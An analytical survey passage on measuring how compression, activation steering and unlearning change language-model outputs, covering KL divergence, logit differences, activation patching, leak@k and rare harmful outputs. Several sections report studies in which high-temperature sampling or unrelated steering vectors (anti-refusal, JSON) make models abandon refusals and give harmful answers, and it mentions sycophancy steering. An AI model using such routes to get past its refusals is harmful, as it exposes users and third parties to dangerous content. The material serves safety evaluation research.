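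The approximations match their measurements well, but the "amplification" depends partly on the choice of cosine similarity. If two logits change from (20, 19) to (19, 20), the logit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.999, while the probabilities go from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73), with a similarity of 0.65. Subtracting 19 from every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but the logits now go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with a similarity of zero, so the apparent amplification disappears.

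The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so amplification can't explain a failure under greedy decoding. It can affect sampling, where poor tokens appear more often when they gain probability.

The second part of the explanation is stronger. On He and colleagues' prompts, the option letters mostly ranked low, and the most probable of them often stayed the same even when the top of the distribution changed greatly. Their published examples are few and easy (one asks which planet is known as the Red Planet), so it is uncertain how often this holds on a test like MMLU.

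The third part is feedback, since each model reads the text it has already generated. He and colleagues found that the original and compressed models' outputs were much more similar at the first step, when both had read only the prompt, than at later ones. Comparing later steps exaggerates the damage, because two good answers in different words also lead to different next-token distributions. In their test of a quantized model, KL rose sharply after the model had answered the question and begun producing superfluous text.

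### Demotion or collapse

The two studies give the same explanation for why option scores can stay good when open generation fails. In Wen and colleagues' test, the wrong options were answers to other questions, so most were implausible for the passage. A right answer ranked third or fourth over the whole vocabulary could easily outrank all three, but in open generation it had to outrank every other token. Its margin was large over the listed options and small over the best unlisted token, so the same disturbance could push it below that token while leaving it above the options.

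Feedback isn't necessary for this failure, since Wen and colleagues measured the rank of the answer's first token, before the model had written anything. Softmax amplification doesn't explain it either, because they used greedy decoding. Of He and colleagues' three mechanisms, only the small number of options applies directly to these cases.

He and colleagues' scores also suggest that errors building up over a long text do not explain all the damage. With eight attention layers removed, Mistral lost 25% of its original score on GSM8K, where a solution takes many steps, and 25% on NQ-Open, where an answer takes a few words. If the damage came mainly from this buildup, GSM8K should have suffered more. The tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The near-total loss on MBPP fits the idea that programs leave less room for error, though the original model solved only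 14% of those problems.

Demotion does not describe the worst outputs well. When He and colleagues removed eight attention layers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it a simple arithmetic problem about selling clips, it started a plausible sentence and then produced random letters and digits. With eight MLP layers removed instead, it kept repeating "your and your". Such text is more than a near-miss at one token, and a model that continues from its own nonsense is unlikely to recover. The model solved the problem correctly when only four layers of either kind were removed.

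The studies may therefore describe different degrees of damage. Wen and colleagues removed scattered weights and allowed at most 32 tokens per answer, which limited how far feedback from earlier tokens could affect later ones. He and colleagues removed whole layers and often required long outputs. Two experiments on the layer-pruned models would help separate the explanations. The first is to score them on the original model's solutions, which would show how many first choices change before any feedback. The second is to draw ten samples per problem to see whether the pruned models can still produce correct solutions.

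## Measuring steering and activation patching

Part of the distance between a steered model and the original is the intended effect, so evaluating steering requires measuring that effect and any side effects separately.

### One distance for two different changes

Suppose a model continues "He is my" with one of three words, and a steering vector is supposed to replace male words with female ones:

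| Token | Original | Intended change only | Side effect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "father" | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.054 |
| "mother" | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.006 |
| "friend" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Forward KL from the original | | 1.05 | 1.04 |

The first vector had the intended effect, but the second only made "friend" more likely and left "father" nine times as likely as "mother". The two resulting distributions have almost the same KL divergence from the original.

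Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, show how to split the total. They merge each pair of words that differ only in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother", into one category. Then

$$\text{KL}(P \parallel Q) = m\,\text{KL}(P^W \parallel Q^W) + \text{KL}(P^Z \parallel Q^Z)$$

where *m* is the original probability of all the paired words (0.6 here), *W* is the split between male and female, and *Z* is the distribution after merging. The first term is the intended change and the second is the side effect. The formula is exact if every pair has the same male-to-female ratio, which is only roughly true of real models.

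Some steering methods include both the wanted behavior and the divergence in their objective. Entesari and colleagues maximize a reward for the wanted behavior minus λ times the KL from the original model, where λ sets how much divergence is allowed for a given gain in reward. This KL measures the total change, so the objective also penalizes the change that the steering is supposed to make.

### Options, logit differences and written replies

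With option scoring, an evaluator can count how often the answer that displays the behavior ranks first, or use the logit difference, which is the target answer's logit minus the alternative's. For two single tokens, this equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the other tokens don't affect it. The logit difference captures shifts too small to change the chosen answer, but it can also rise when the model would rarely write either token. If steering raises the probability of "A" from 0.001 to 0.008 and leaves "B" at 0.001, the logit difference rises by 2.1 nats, but the model still nearly always writes something else. The evaluator can instead let the model write a reply and have a judge grade it.

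In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) made an early criticism of relying on multiple-choice answers to measure steering. They tested steering vectors from Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2 7B Chat. One vector was supposed to make the model corrigible, meaning willing to accept changes to itself. When a prompt asked whether the model authorized a more formal tone and listed two answers, the steered model chose "Yes, I authorize this change". When the answers weren't listed, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

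Written replies can also fail to show an effect of steering. Pres and colleagues steered a model toward myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and had it complete a sentence about getting a new car now or a better one in a year. The model wrote that it would wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 as the next token, and the short-term words in the top ten had a total probability of about 0.56, so sampling would often have produced the opposite reply. Without steering, none of the ten most likely tokens was a short-term word.

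Pres and colleagues proposed comparing the likelihoods of prewritten answers before and after steering, separately for answers that display the behavior and answers that display its opposite. The myopia vector made both kinds less likely, but it lowered the likelihood of far-sighted answers more. Measuring only the difference between the two kinds would have made the steering look successful and hidden the drop in myopic answers. GPT-4 wrote the answers, so they may not resemble anything Llama would have written.

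### The 2026 re-test

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, re-tested three of the published vectors on the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models. They measured the change in the log-likelihood margin between the two answer letters, and had three language models grade the written replies from 0 to 10. Positive numbers mean more of the named behavior:

| Behavior | Model | Letter margin (nats) | Written replies (points) |
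|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.8 | +0.3 |
| | 13B | +3.8 | +2.7 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.8 | −0.4 |
| | 13B | +3.8 | +0.1 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| | 13B | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The refusal vector pushed models strongly toward the letter of the refusing answer but had no clear effect on written replies. The sycophancy vector did the reverse, although its effect on the 13B model's replies was within the margin of error. The grading seems sound, since the judges' median scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 replies.

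The steering strengths differed because Gao and colleagues followed the published protocol, using strength 1 for letters and 2 for text. This could partly explain the result for sycophancy, but it makes the missing effect on refusals more surprising. Nearly every reply may already have scored at one end of the refusal scale, which would explain why one judge's scores did not change at all and had a confidence interval of zero width.

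Option scores can also be affected by having little room to rise. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B chose the sycophantic letter 86% of the time before steering and 82% after steering at the layer their method selected. In open text, judged sycophancy rose from 0.39 to 0.88 on a 0-to-1 scale. The two tests used different vectors, so this is not a direct comparison of metrics.

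Their main question was how to choose the layer at which to add the vector. Trying 22 layers at five strengths takes 110 runs per behavior. Hundia and colleagues instead ranked the layers by how well the training examples with and without the behavior separate along the vector:

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}_+ - \text{mean}_-|}{\sqrt{(\text{var}_+ + \text{var}_-)/2}}$$

The means and variances are those of the examples' positions along the vector. This needs no steered runs. They tested five behaviors in three models and compared the improvement at the top-ranked layers to the improvement at the best layer of the full search. These are the medians:

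| Test and source of the vector | Top-ranked layer | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Options, from the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open text, average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Open text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Open text, last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

The rule for choosing layers therefore carries over fairly well from answer options to open text, though trying only one layer is risky for some kinds of vector. Checking individual answers with the same geometry did not carry over. For three of the five behaviors, an activation's position along the vector had a correlation of 0.92 to 1.00 with whether the chosen letter displayed the behavior. In open text, the correlations varied widely between behaviors and models. The open-text tests had only 32 prompts per behavior and one judge, so small differences in their results mean little.

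Two careful tests on the same facts can rank models in opposite orders. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined vectors meant to make models correct their users' mistakes. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one from a user who was wrong and one from a user who was right. A vector that makes the model contradict everybody does well on the first prompt and badly on the second. When they scored complete answer options, steering improved Qwen3-14B's results with mistaken users without worsening its results with correct users, but it worsened DeepSeek-V2-Lite's results with correct users.

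Three people then rated the models' written replies, and their ratings reversed the earlier verdicts on the two models. DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, and did no worse with users who were right. Qwen gained only 1.6 points with users who were wrong, too little to distinguish from zero. A 64-token limit cut off nearly all the replies, so this result may not hold for full-length answers.

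### Steering toward a letter instead of a meaning

Option scoring can also count the wrong effect as a success. Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". A vector from "taboo" to "expected" might promote the idea of expected behavior or just the letter C. To tell which, they kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters.

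With the original letters, the vectors raised the target's margin by 4.6 nats on average. Under the five other assignments, they still raised the margin of the old letters by 3.0 to 4.1 nats. The margin of the intended meanings changed by −1.0 to +2.2 nats, and it fell in two of the assignments.

This does not happen with every model or dataset. In a larger test that also varied the symbols and their order, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the symbol, while three other models did the opposite. On a dataset about whether actions are good or bad, the models on average followed the meaning under every reassignment. Letter-following also probably does not explain the refusal result above, since swapping A and B in the published refusal and hallucination tests left the effect almost unchanged.

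The remedy was to average the vectors from all six letter assignments. The gain under the original letters fell from 4.6 to 1.3 nats, but the gain when the options were words rose from 2.8 to 3.9 nats. An evaluator who looked only at the original letters would have rejected the averaged vector, even though it steered the meaning better.

### How strength affects the target and the rest

More strength does not always mean more of the target. Near the end of the model, adding α times the steering vector raises the logit of each token *i* by about α*u*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ measures how strongly the vector favors that token. If we ignore the final normalization, the new probabilities and their rate of change are

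$$p_i(\alpha) = \frac{p_i e^{\alpha u_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{\alpha u_j}}, \qquad \frac{d \log p_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha} = u_i - \bar{u}(\alpha)$$

where *ū* is the average push, weighted by the current probabilities. A token gains probability only while its own push is above the average. The average rises with α, because the favored tokens get more and more of the weight. If some other token has a stronger push than the target, the target's probability eventually peaks and falls.

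Take a target word with a push of 1, an ordinary word with a push of 0, and a junk token that is very unlikely at first but has a push of 1.5:

| Strength | Target | Ordinary word | Junk token | Logit difference, target minus ordinary | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.0001 | −2.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.280 | 0.719 | 0.0015 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.920 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
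| 12 | 0.553 | 0.0001 | 0.447 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 16 | 0.144 | <0.0001 | 0.856 | 13.1 | 14.1 |

The logit difference rises steadily throughout, even after the output has become unusable. Target probability does show the collapse, but it can be 0.55 at either a moderate steering strength or one that ruins the output, and the KL divergence distinguishes these two cases.

If the vector pushes no token more strongly than the target, the target ends up with all the probability, and the model repeats it. Park and colleagues stopped their experiments when the words expressing the target concept reached 99.99% of the probability on all paired words, because stronger steering typically made the distribution collapse onto a single token. Normalization changes the details when the vector is added in an earlier layer, but a very long vector still outweighs everything else in the hidden state, so the output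 depends on the vector and hardly at all on the prompt.

Collapse can also mislead graders of written replies. Hundia and colleagues noticed that graders sometimes mistook nonsense for hallucination, which would count as success for a hallucination vector. So they accepted a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 replies were fluent. For most combinations, either very few replies were broken or a large majority were, which suggests that text goes from usable to broken fairly abruptly.

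### Equal length is not an equal dose

To show that an effect comes from a particular vector, researchers often compare it to random vectors of the same length. But a model's output is far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues express this for a small push of strength *c* along a direction *v*:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v$$

*F* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the next-token distribution is to movement in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of *v*ᵀ*Fv*. If one value is 100 times the other, the vector with the smaller value needs ten times the strength to reach the same KL.

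Gao and colleagues split each social-norms vector into the part that affects the answer letters' logits and the part orthogonal to it. When they rescaled both parts to the same length, the first changed the distribution over the letters by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.244 nats and the second by 0.0026. Shafran and Geva's measurements showed that random vectors are also too weak a comparison in general, because differences between average activations move the logits more than random vectors of equal length do.

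The effect of a fixed multiplier also varies across concepts. *RAPTOR* (2026) calculated the steering strength needed to move activations to a chosen position along each concept's direction. Typical values were about 4 to 12, depending on the dataset, but some cases needed 249.

Luo and colleagues match steering vectors on KL divergence before comparing them. They run the original and steered models on neutral prompts unrelated to the target behavior, and adjust each vector's strength until the forward KL over 16 tokens is between 0.09 and 0.11. They don't use behavior scores to set the strength. The vectors then have about the same side effect on neutral text, so the evaluator can compare their intended effects.

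The main test compared an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B with 320 random directions matched on KL divergence. The behavior score was the logit difference between two answers. The vector raised this score by 4.23, more than any of the random directions, which raised it by 1.12 on average (26.5% as much).

The average of 1.12 is surprising because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so small effects should cancel. Disturbing the model at all apparently tended to raise the score, perhaps because it weakened a preference that the original model had. Without the random directions for comparison, an evaluator would credit the vector with this part of the gain.

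Beating random directions is also limited evidence that a vector's exact direction matters, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost all nearly perpendicular to it. Luo and colleagues tried other directions at the same KL, and those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect. Reversing the vector changed the score by −3.90, so direction clearly matters, but many rather different directions would have worked almost as well.

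Matching on neutral prompts can miss a side effect that appears only on certain other prompts. A weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests, for example, may add nothing to the KL on neutral prompts. Luo and colleagues detected a side effect of this kind because they looked for it specifically, using the prompts described above from users who were right.

### Controls matched on entropy

Some measures of the intended effect rise whenever the distribution gets flatter. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) developed Neural FOXP2, a method that steers Llama 3 8B to answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. For Hindi, they measure success as the probability of all Hindi tokens minus that of all English tokens, over the first three tokens of a reply. This difference was −0.55 in the original model. An intervention that just spread the probability evenly over the two languages would raise it to zero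 without creating any preference for Hindi.

A control matched on entropy addresses this by changing the spread of the distribution as much as the real intervention does, but in a direction unrelated to Hindi. If the control produces a similar gain, flattening explains the result. A control matched on KL does the same for overall distance. Saha and colleagues' main comparison has neither control, but their ablations show why one would be useful. Two incomplete versions of the method ended at −0.01 and −0.07, which flattening alone might achieve. The full method ended at +0.30, so Hindi had overtaken English, which is harder to explain by flattening. Random edits of the same size reached only −0.49.

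These numbers need some caution. In the accompanying text, the method "is expected to improve" the scores, which is a strange way to describe finished measurements. Also, an explicit instruction to answer in Hindi raised the language detector's score only from 0.12 to 0.36, surprisingly little for a model that can write Hindi.

### KL and rank for unrelated tokens

A KL or entropy match controls the total change but does not show which tokens changed. Park and colleagues looked at this directly, using the merged distribution *Z* from the start of this section. Besides the KL between the merged distributions before and after steering, they computed a rank difference:

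$$\sum_z P^Z(z)\left|\frac{1}{\text{rank}_{\text{after}}(z)} - \frac{1}{\text{rank}_{\text{before}}(z)}\right|$$

One paper compared ordinary steering, which adds the vector to the final hidden state, with a method called dual steering. Dual steering aims to reach a given score for the target concept with the smallest possible forward KL from the original output distribution. It takes many small steps and adjusts each one for how sensitive the output currently is to each direction. One test steered Gemma-3-4B toward third-person verbs after a text ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

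Dual steering did better than ordinary steering on both metrics, with a lower KL and a lower rank difference across the concepts tested, both in Gemma and in a model that matches images to captions. When the vector was the difference between average hidden states, ordinary steering kept the KL low for several concepts but still shifted the ranking of unrelated tokens considerably, a side effect that only the rank difference showed.

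Near-ties can produce a low KL with a high rank difference. If three merged categories go from (0.41, 0.39, 0.20) to (0.39, 0.41, 0.20), the KL is only 0.001, but the rank difference is 0.40. A change from the same starting distribution to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) has a KL of 0.085 and a rank difference of zero. A low KL with a high rank difference is therefore not necessarily a warning, and checking the size of the probability gaps between the reordered tokens would show whether it is.

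Park and colleagues steered only at the final layer, where the geometry is simplest. Most published steering vectors are applied at middle layers, and it is not known whether dual steering would keep its advantage there.

### Activation patching

Steering adds a new signal to a model, while activation patching copies an existing signal from one run to another to find out which part of the model performs a computation. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces the output of one component with the output it had on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the model moves toward "Paris", that component carries some of the relevant information. The researcher repeats this for every component and ranks the components by how far each moves the answer.

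The ranking depends on how one measures the movement. Suppose only "Paris" and "Rome" compete, and that copying four components in turn raises the logit difference between them by 2 each time:

| Components copied | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | KL from the Eiffel Tower run | Rank of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 3.86 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.119 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.60 | tied |
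| 3 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 1 |

The four components in this example are identical, so any differences in their measured contributions come only from the order of copying. The components contribute equally when measured by logit difference. The second and third contribute nearly four times as much as the first and last when measured by probability. The first contributes most and the last almost nothing when measured by KL. Rank changes only when "Paris" overtakes "Rome".

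A given change in logits changes the probability least near certainty. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.2 logits, as does raising it from 1% to 99%, but the first changes the probability by less than 0.01 and the second by 0.98. Someone reading the model's output would notice only the second change, though someone tracing the computation may find that the two are equally large contributions.

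Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If the logit difference starts at −4 and a component lowers it to −6, the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.018 to 0.002. That drop is less than 2% of the distance between the two runs when measured by probability, but 25% when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda raised this problem in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), where they compared several metrics and recommended the logit difference. They also found that the results depend on how the researcher alters the prompt, a point that Saha and colleagues cite in designing their own tests.

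The logit difference covers only the two tokens the researcher picked. Patching a component's activation can make "London" the top answer without changing the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". KL divergence over the full vocabulary would detect this change but not show what it was. A component that raises "Paris" and one that lowers "Rome" can also change the logit difference by the same amount, so it helps to report the two logits separately, as Pres and colleagues did with their two sets of answers.

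The main argument for the logit difference is that components' contributions to it add up, so a researcher can divide the credit among them. Gao and colleagues' steering experiments offer a more recent test. The researchers predicted how the letters' logit differences would change by assuming that each change was proportional to the push. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.96 at a strength of 0.2 but only 0.83 at 0.8. Activation patching replaces a component's whole output, which can be a much larger change than a weak push, so the effects of patching components separately may not add up to the effect of patching them together, even in logits.

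## Rare outputs and safety

An intervention can leave a model's usual outputs almost unchanged and still make a harmful one far more common. Suppose a model reveals someone's home address in one of every 10,000 responses to a certain prompt, and an intervention raises that to one in 100. The probabilities of all the other responses fall by the same small proportion, so the most likely response stays the same.

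| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the leak | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one leak in 100 samples | 1% | 63% |
| Chance of at least one leak in 1,000 samples | 10% | over 99.9% |

Greedy decoding never produces the leak in either model. Total variation between the two response distributions is 0.0099, and the forward KL is

$$0.0001\log\frac{0.0001}{0.01} + 0.9999\log\frac{0.9999}{0.99} = -0.00046 + 0.00995 = 0.0095$$

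The leak contributes only the small negative term, while the positive term comes from the 1% of probability that the other responses lost. The reverse KL, which weights the log ratio by the new probability, is 0.036 nats, nearly four times the forward KL but still easy to overlook.

Total variation limits how much probability the leak can gain, but an extra 0.01, which hardly matters for a common output, is a hundredfold increase here. Averaging over tokens makes the change even harder to see. If responses are 200 tokens long and nothing else has changed, the forward KL is about 0.00005 nats per token, a thirtieth of the figure llama.cpp lists for an 8-bit Llama 3.

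### Measuring the probability itself

An evaluator who knows which output matters can estimate its probability directly. If the output is one exact text, such as a phone number in a fixed sentence, the evaluator can use teacher forcing and multiply the token probabilities, without any sampling. For a category with many possible wordings, such as instructions for a crime, the evaluator has to draw samples and count how many belong to it.

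A count of zero does not mean a probability of zero. If *n* samples contain no unwanted response, the 95% upper limit on its probability is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 100 clean samples rule out only probabilities above about 3%. In the example, the altered model would pass such a test 37% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it would produce about ten leaks and the original would usually produce none. Showing that the probability is below 0.0001 would take about 30,000 clean samples.

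For much rarer events, plain sampling becomes impractical. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where the danger is a harmful output that only a few unusual inputs trigger. Such probabilities can be estimated by breaking the event into stages and multiplying the stages' conditional probabilities. Six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance give a probability of one in a million, and each stage is common enough to sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested estimators on tiny models, including one with two layers, so the approach needs more development before it can be used routinely on a chat model.

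### Unlearning that greedy decoding cannot check

Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge, such as personal data or copyrighted text, from a trained model. A single leak can be serious, yet developers have mostly tested unlearned models with greedy decoding. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sampled outputs from these models instead.

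One test used TOFU, a benchmark about 200 fictitious authors, and a small model that had learned about the authors and then unlearned some of them. The researchers drew 1,024 answers to a single question and scored each by its word overlap with the right answer. Pairs of unlearning methods had the same score under greedy decoding but very different distributions of scores under sampling. Because this comparison used one question, it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Across the benchmark, two of the methods had the same average score under sampling as under greedy decoding, but the scores of individual answers varied considerably.

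The other test used a version of Llama 2 that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding suggested that the knowledge was gone, but sampling produced correct answers. For each question, Scholten and colleagues calculated an upper confidence limit on the leak probability, using the general form of the formula above. The limit exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. The limit lies above the observed rate, and by more when there are fewer samples, so a limit above 10% does not mean that a question leaked one time in ten. For example, 28 samples with no leaks still give an upper limit of 10%.

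### Leakage within *k* samples

A user who can ask the same question many times needs only one answer to leak. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the worst of *k* samples. If *S*ⱼ is the leakage score of the *j*th sampled answer, between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

If each answer either leaks, with probability *p*, or doesn't, leak@*k* equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the formula behind the 63% in the opening example. To estimate it, an evaluator draws more than *k* answers and averages the highest score over every possible group of *k*. If one of four answers leaks, three of the six pairs contain it, so the estimated leak@2 is 0.5.

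Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question from Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, Llama 2 7B on a set of news articles, and Zephyr-7B on questions about hazardous knowledge. These are some of the TOFU results at temperature 1 with top-p off. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 8 | *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
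| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Leakage rises steeply with *k* for nearly every method. However, the model in the second row was never trained on data about the authors in question, and it still gives the right answer at least once in 128 samples 62% of the time. It must be guessing, which is feasible when the question asks for, say, an author's field. Only the excess over this baseline is evidence of remembered data. For NPO, a widely used unlearning method, the excess is 0.04 at one sample and 0.12 at 128. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are below the baseline throughout, so these numbers don't support the paper's general conclusion that unlearned models fail to forget.

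A question about a news article has the same complication. It asks which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant greedy answers, but each produced the right number, 669, at least once in 64 samples, as did the model retrained without the article.

The number of samples can change which method looks best. LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO with one sample but more with 128. Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty as a remedy that makes answers about the unlearned material less varied, but here it slightly increased leakage. RULE, developed by Reisizadeh and colleagues, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and trains it against the leaks found. RULE's score is so far below the baseline that the model must be avoiding right answers, since a model that simply didn't know them would give more of them.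 That may be enough for a developer who only wants to keep the information out of the output.

The sampling settings mattered as much as the number of samples, *k*. Leakage on TOFU barely rose with *k* when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but it did rise when top-p was off, even at temperature 0.2. A top-p of 0.2 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2, so decoding is almost greedy. A leak test at one setting can therefore be a poor guide to leakage in a product that uses another.

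Low leakage can also mean that unlearning has broken the model. The Zephyr model unlearned with NPO had a leak score of zero in its free-text answers to the hazardous-knowledge questions because it wrote gibberish.

### Refusals at high temperature

Sampling can also produce non-refusals to prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts each of seven chat models refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten samples per prompt from each model. At temperature 2, the samples kept 91.9% of the greedy refusals on average. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts had at least one coherent non-refusal among the ten samples.

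If every prompt had the same 8% chance of losing its refusal in each sample, about 57% would lose it at least once in ten samples. The actual figures are lower, partly because some lost refusals were incoherent text and partly, apparently, because a minority of prompts account for most of the losses. Some losses are improvements, since the models had refused some harmless requests.

Temperature 2 is unusually high. Llama-3.1-8B kept 98.5% to 99.7% of its greedy refusals at temperature 1 and 97.5% to 98.6% at 1.5, depending on the dataset, but only about 92% at 2. With the model's default top-p, nearly all its text at temperature 2 was degenerate, so Howard and colleagues had to use a different method to exclude unlikely tokens.

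They also sampled responses at temperature 2 to prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, and only 0.72% to 1.40% of the samples were harmful. This is good evidence that sampling does not generally bring out hidden harmful behavior. It is less reassuring for a service that draws many samples, because the rate is close to the 1% in the opening example. However, the harmful samples may come from a few borderline prompts, and the three models that judged the samples may have mislabeled some of them.

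A changed first token is a poor sign that a model has stopped refusing. Howard and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 100 pairs of related harmful and harmless requests. On prompts the model refused, 43% of samples at temperature 2 diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, but about half of those still opened with different refusal wording. On the same dataset, 93% of the model's refusals survived.

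Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found much instability but no overall rise in compliance. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five random seeds. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. These are the shares of prompts whose label changed between seeds at a single temperature:

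| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The seed has no effect at temperature 0, so the first row reflects rounding differences and inconsistent judging. Much of the remaining instability involved requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear what the model should do.

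Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that less coherent replies may explain this. The result does not necessarily contradict the loss of refusals that Howard and colleagues measured at high temperature. They followed only prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding, so the number of refusals could fall but not rise. Larsen counted all prompts, including those that the model answered under greedy decoding but sometimes refused under sampling.

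Howard and colleagues' remedy is to check the start of the greedy response before sampling. If the model would refuse, the user gets the greedy refusal. Otherwise, the decoder samples as usual. The check raised the share of preserved refusals at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. However, it also preserves mistaken refusals and does nothing about harmful requests that the model answers under greedy decoding.

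### Harmless steering that weakens refusals

Activation steering can make harmful answers more common even when its purpose is unrelated to safety. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests and vectors meant to make the model answer in JSON, a structured data format, in three chat models. The JSON vectors raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

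The researchers then gave the models 400 undisguised harmful requests and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. The vector against refusals raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. That is a large failure, but the vector was designed to suppress refusals, and nothing in its construction separated justified refusals from the rest. The JSON vector is a cleaner test of side effects. It raised Llama-2-7B's rate from zero to 11.5%, or 46 of the 400 requests.

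On another set of harmful requests, two automated judges measured how often the models refused before and after JSON steering:

| Model | Smaller judge: before, after | Larger judge: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85%, 75% | 90%, 86% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25%, 23% | 86%, 83% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 85%, 70% | 90%, 85% |

Refusals fell in all six comparisons, but the size of the fall depends on the judge. One judge found that the unsteered Llama 3 refused 25% of the requests, while the other put the figure at 86%. At least one of them must be misclassifying that model's replies, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

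The side effect is at least partly avoidable. When Xiong and colleagues built the anti-refusal vector from a mixture of answered harmless requests and refused harmful ones, Llama 3 gave harmful answers 5% of the time, close to the original model's rate. This vector still reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 1%.

### Divergence in the first few tokens

Xiong and colleagues also measured the KL between the original and steered models at each token, using teacher forcing on 125 harmful responses written by another model. In Llama 3 and Gemma, KL was highest in the first few tokens and then quickly leveled off. They attribute this to safety training acting mostly on the opening of a reply. A model that has started to refuse or comply usually continues to do so.

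The fixed text contributes to this pattern because, after the opening of a compliant response, both models predict more compliance and their distributions differ little. KL also doesn't show which tokens gained probability. A vector for JSON should change the first token even if it doesn't weaken refusals, because a JSON answer typically starts with a bracket. The early peak is therefore consistent with weakened refusals but does not prove them.

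An average over the whole response can hide such a change almost completely. Suppose that the original model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and the steered model 70% of the time. After the first token, they agree exactly. The forward KL at that token is

$$0.98\log\frac{0.98}{0.70} + 0.02\log\frac{0.02}{0.30} = 0.28$$

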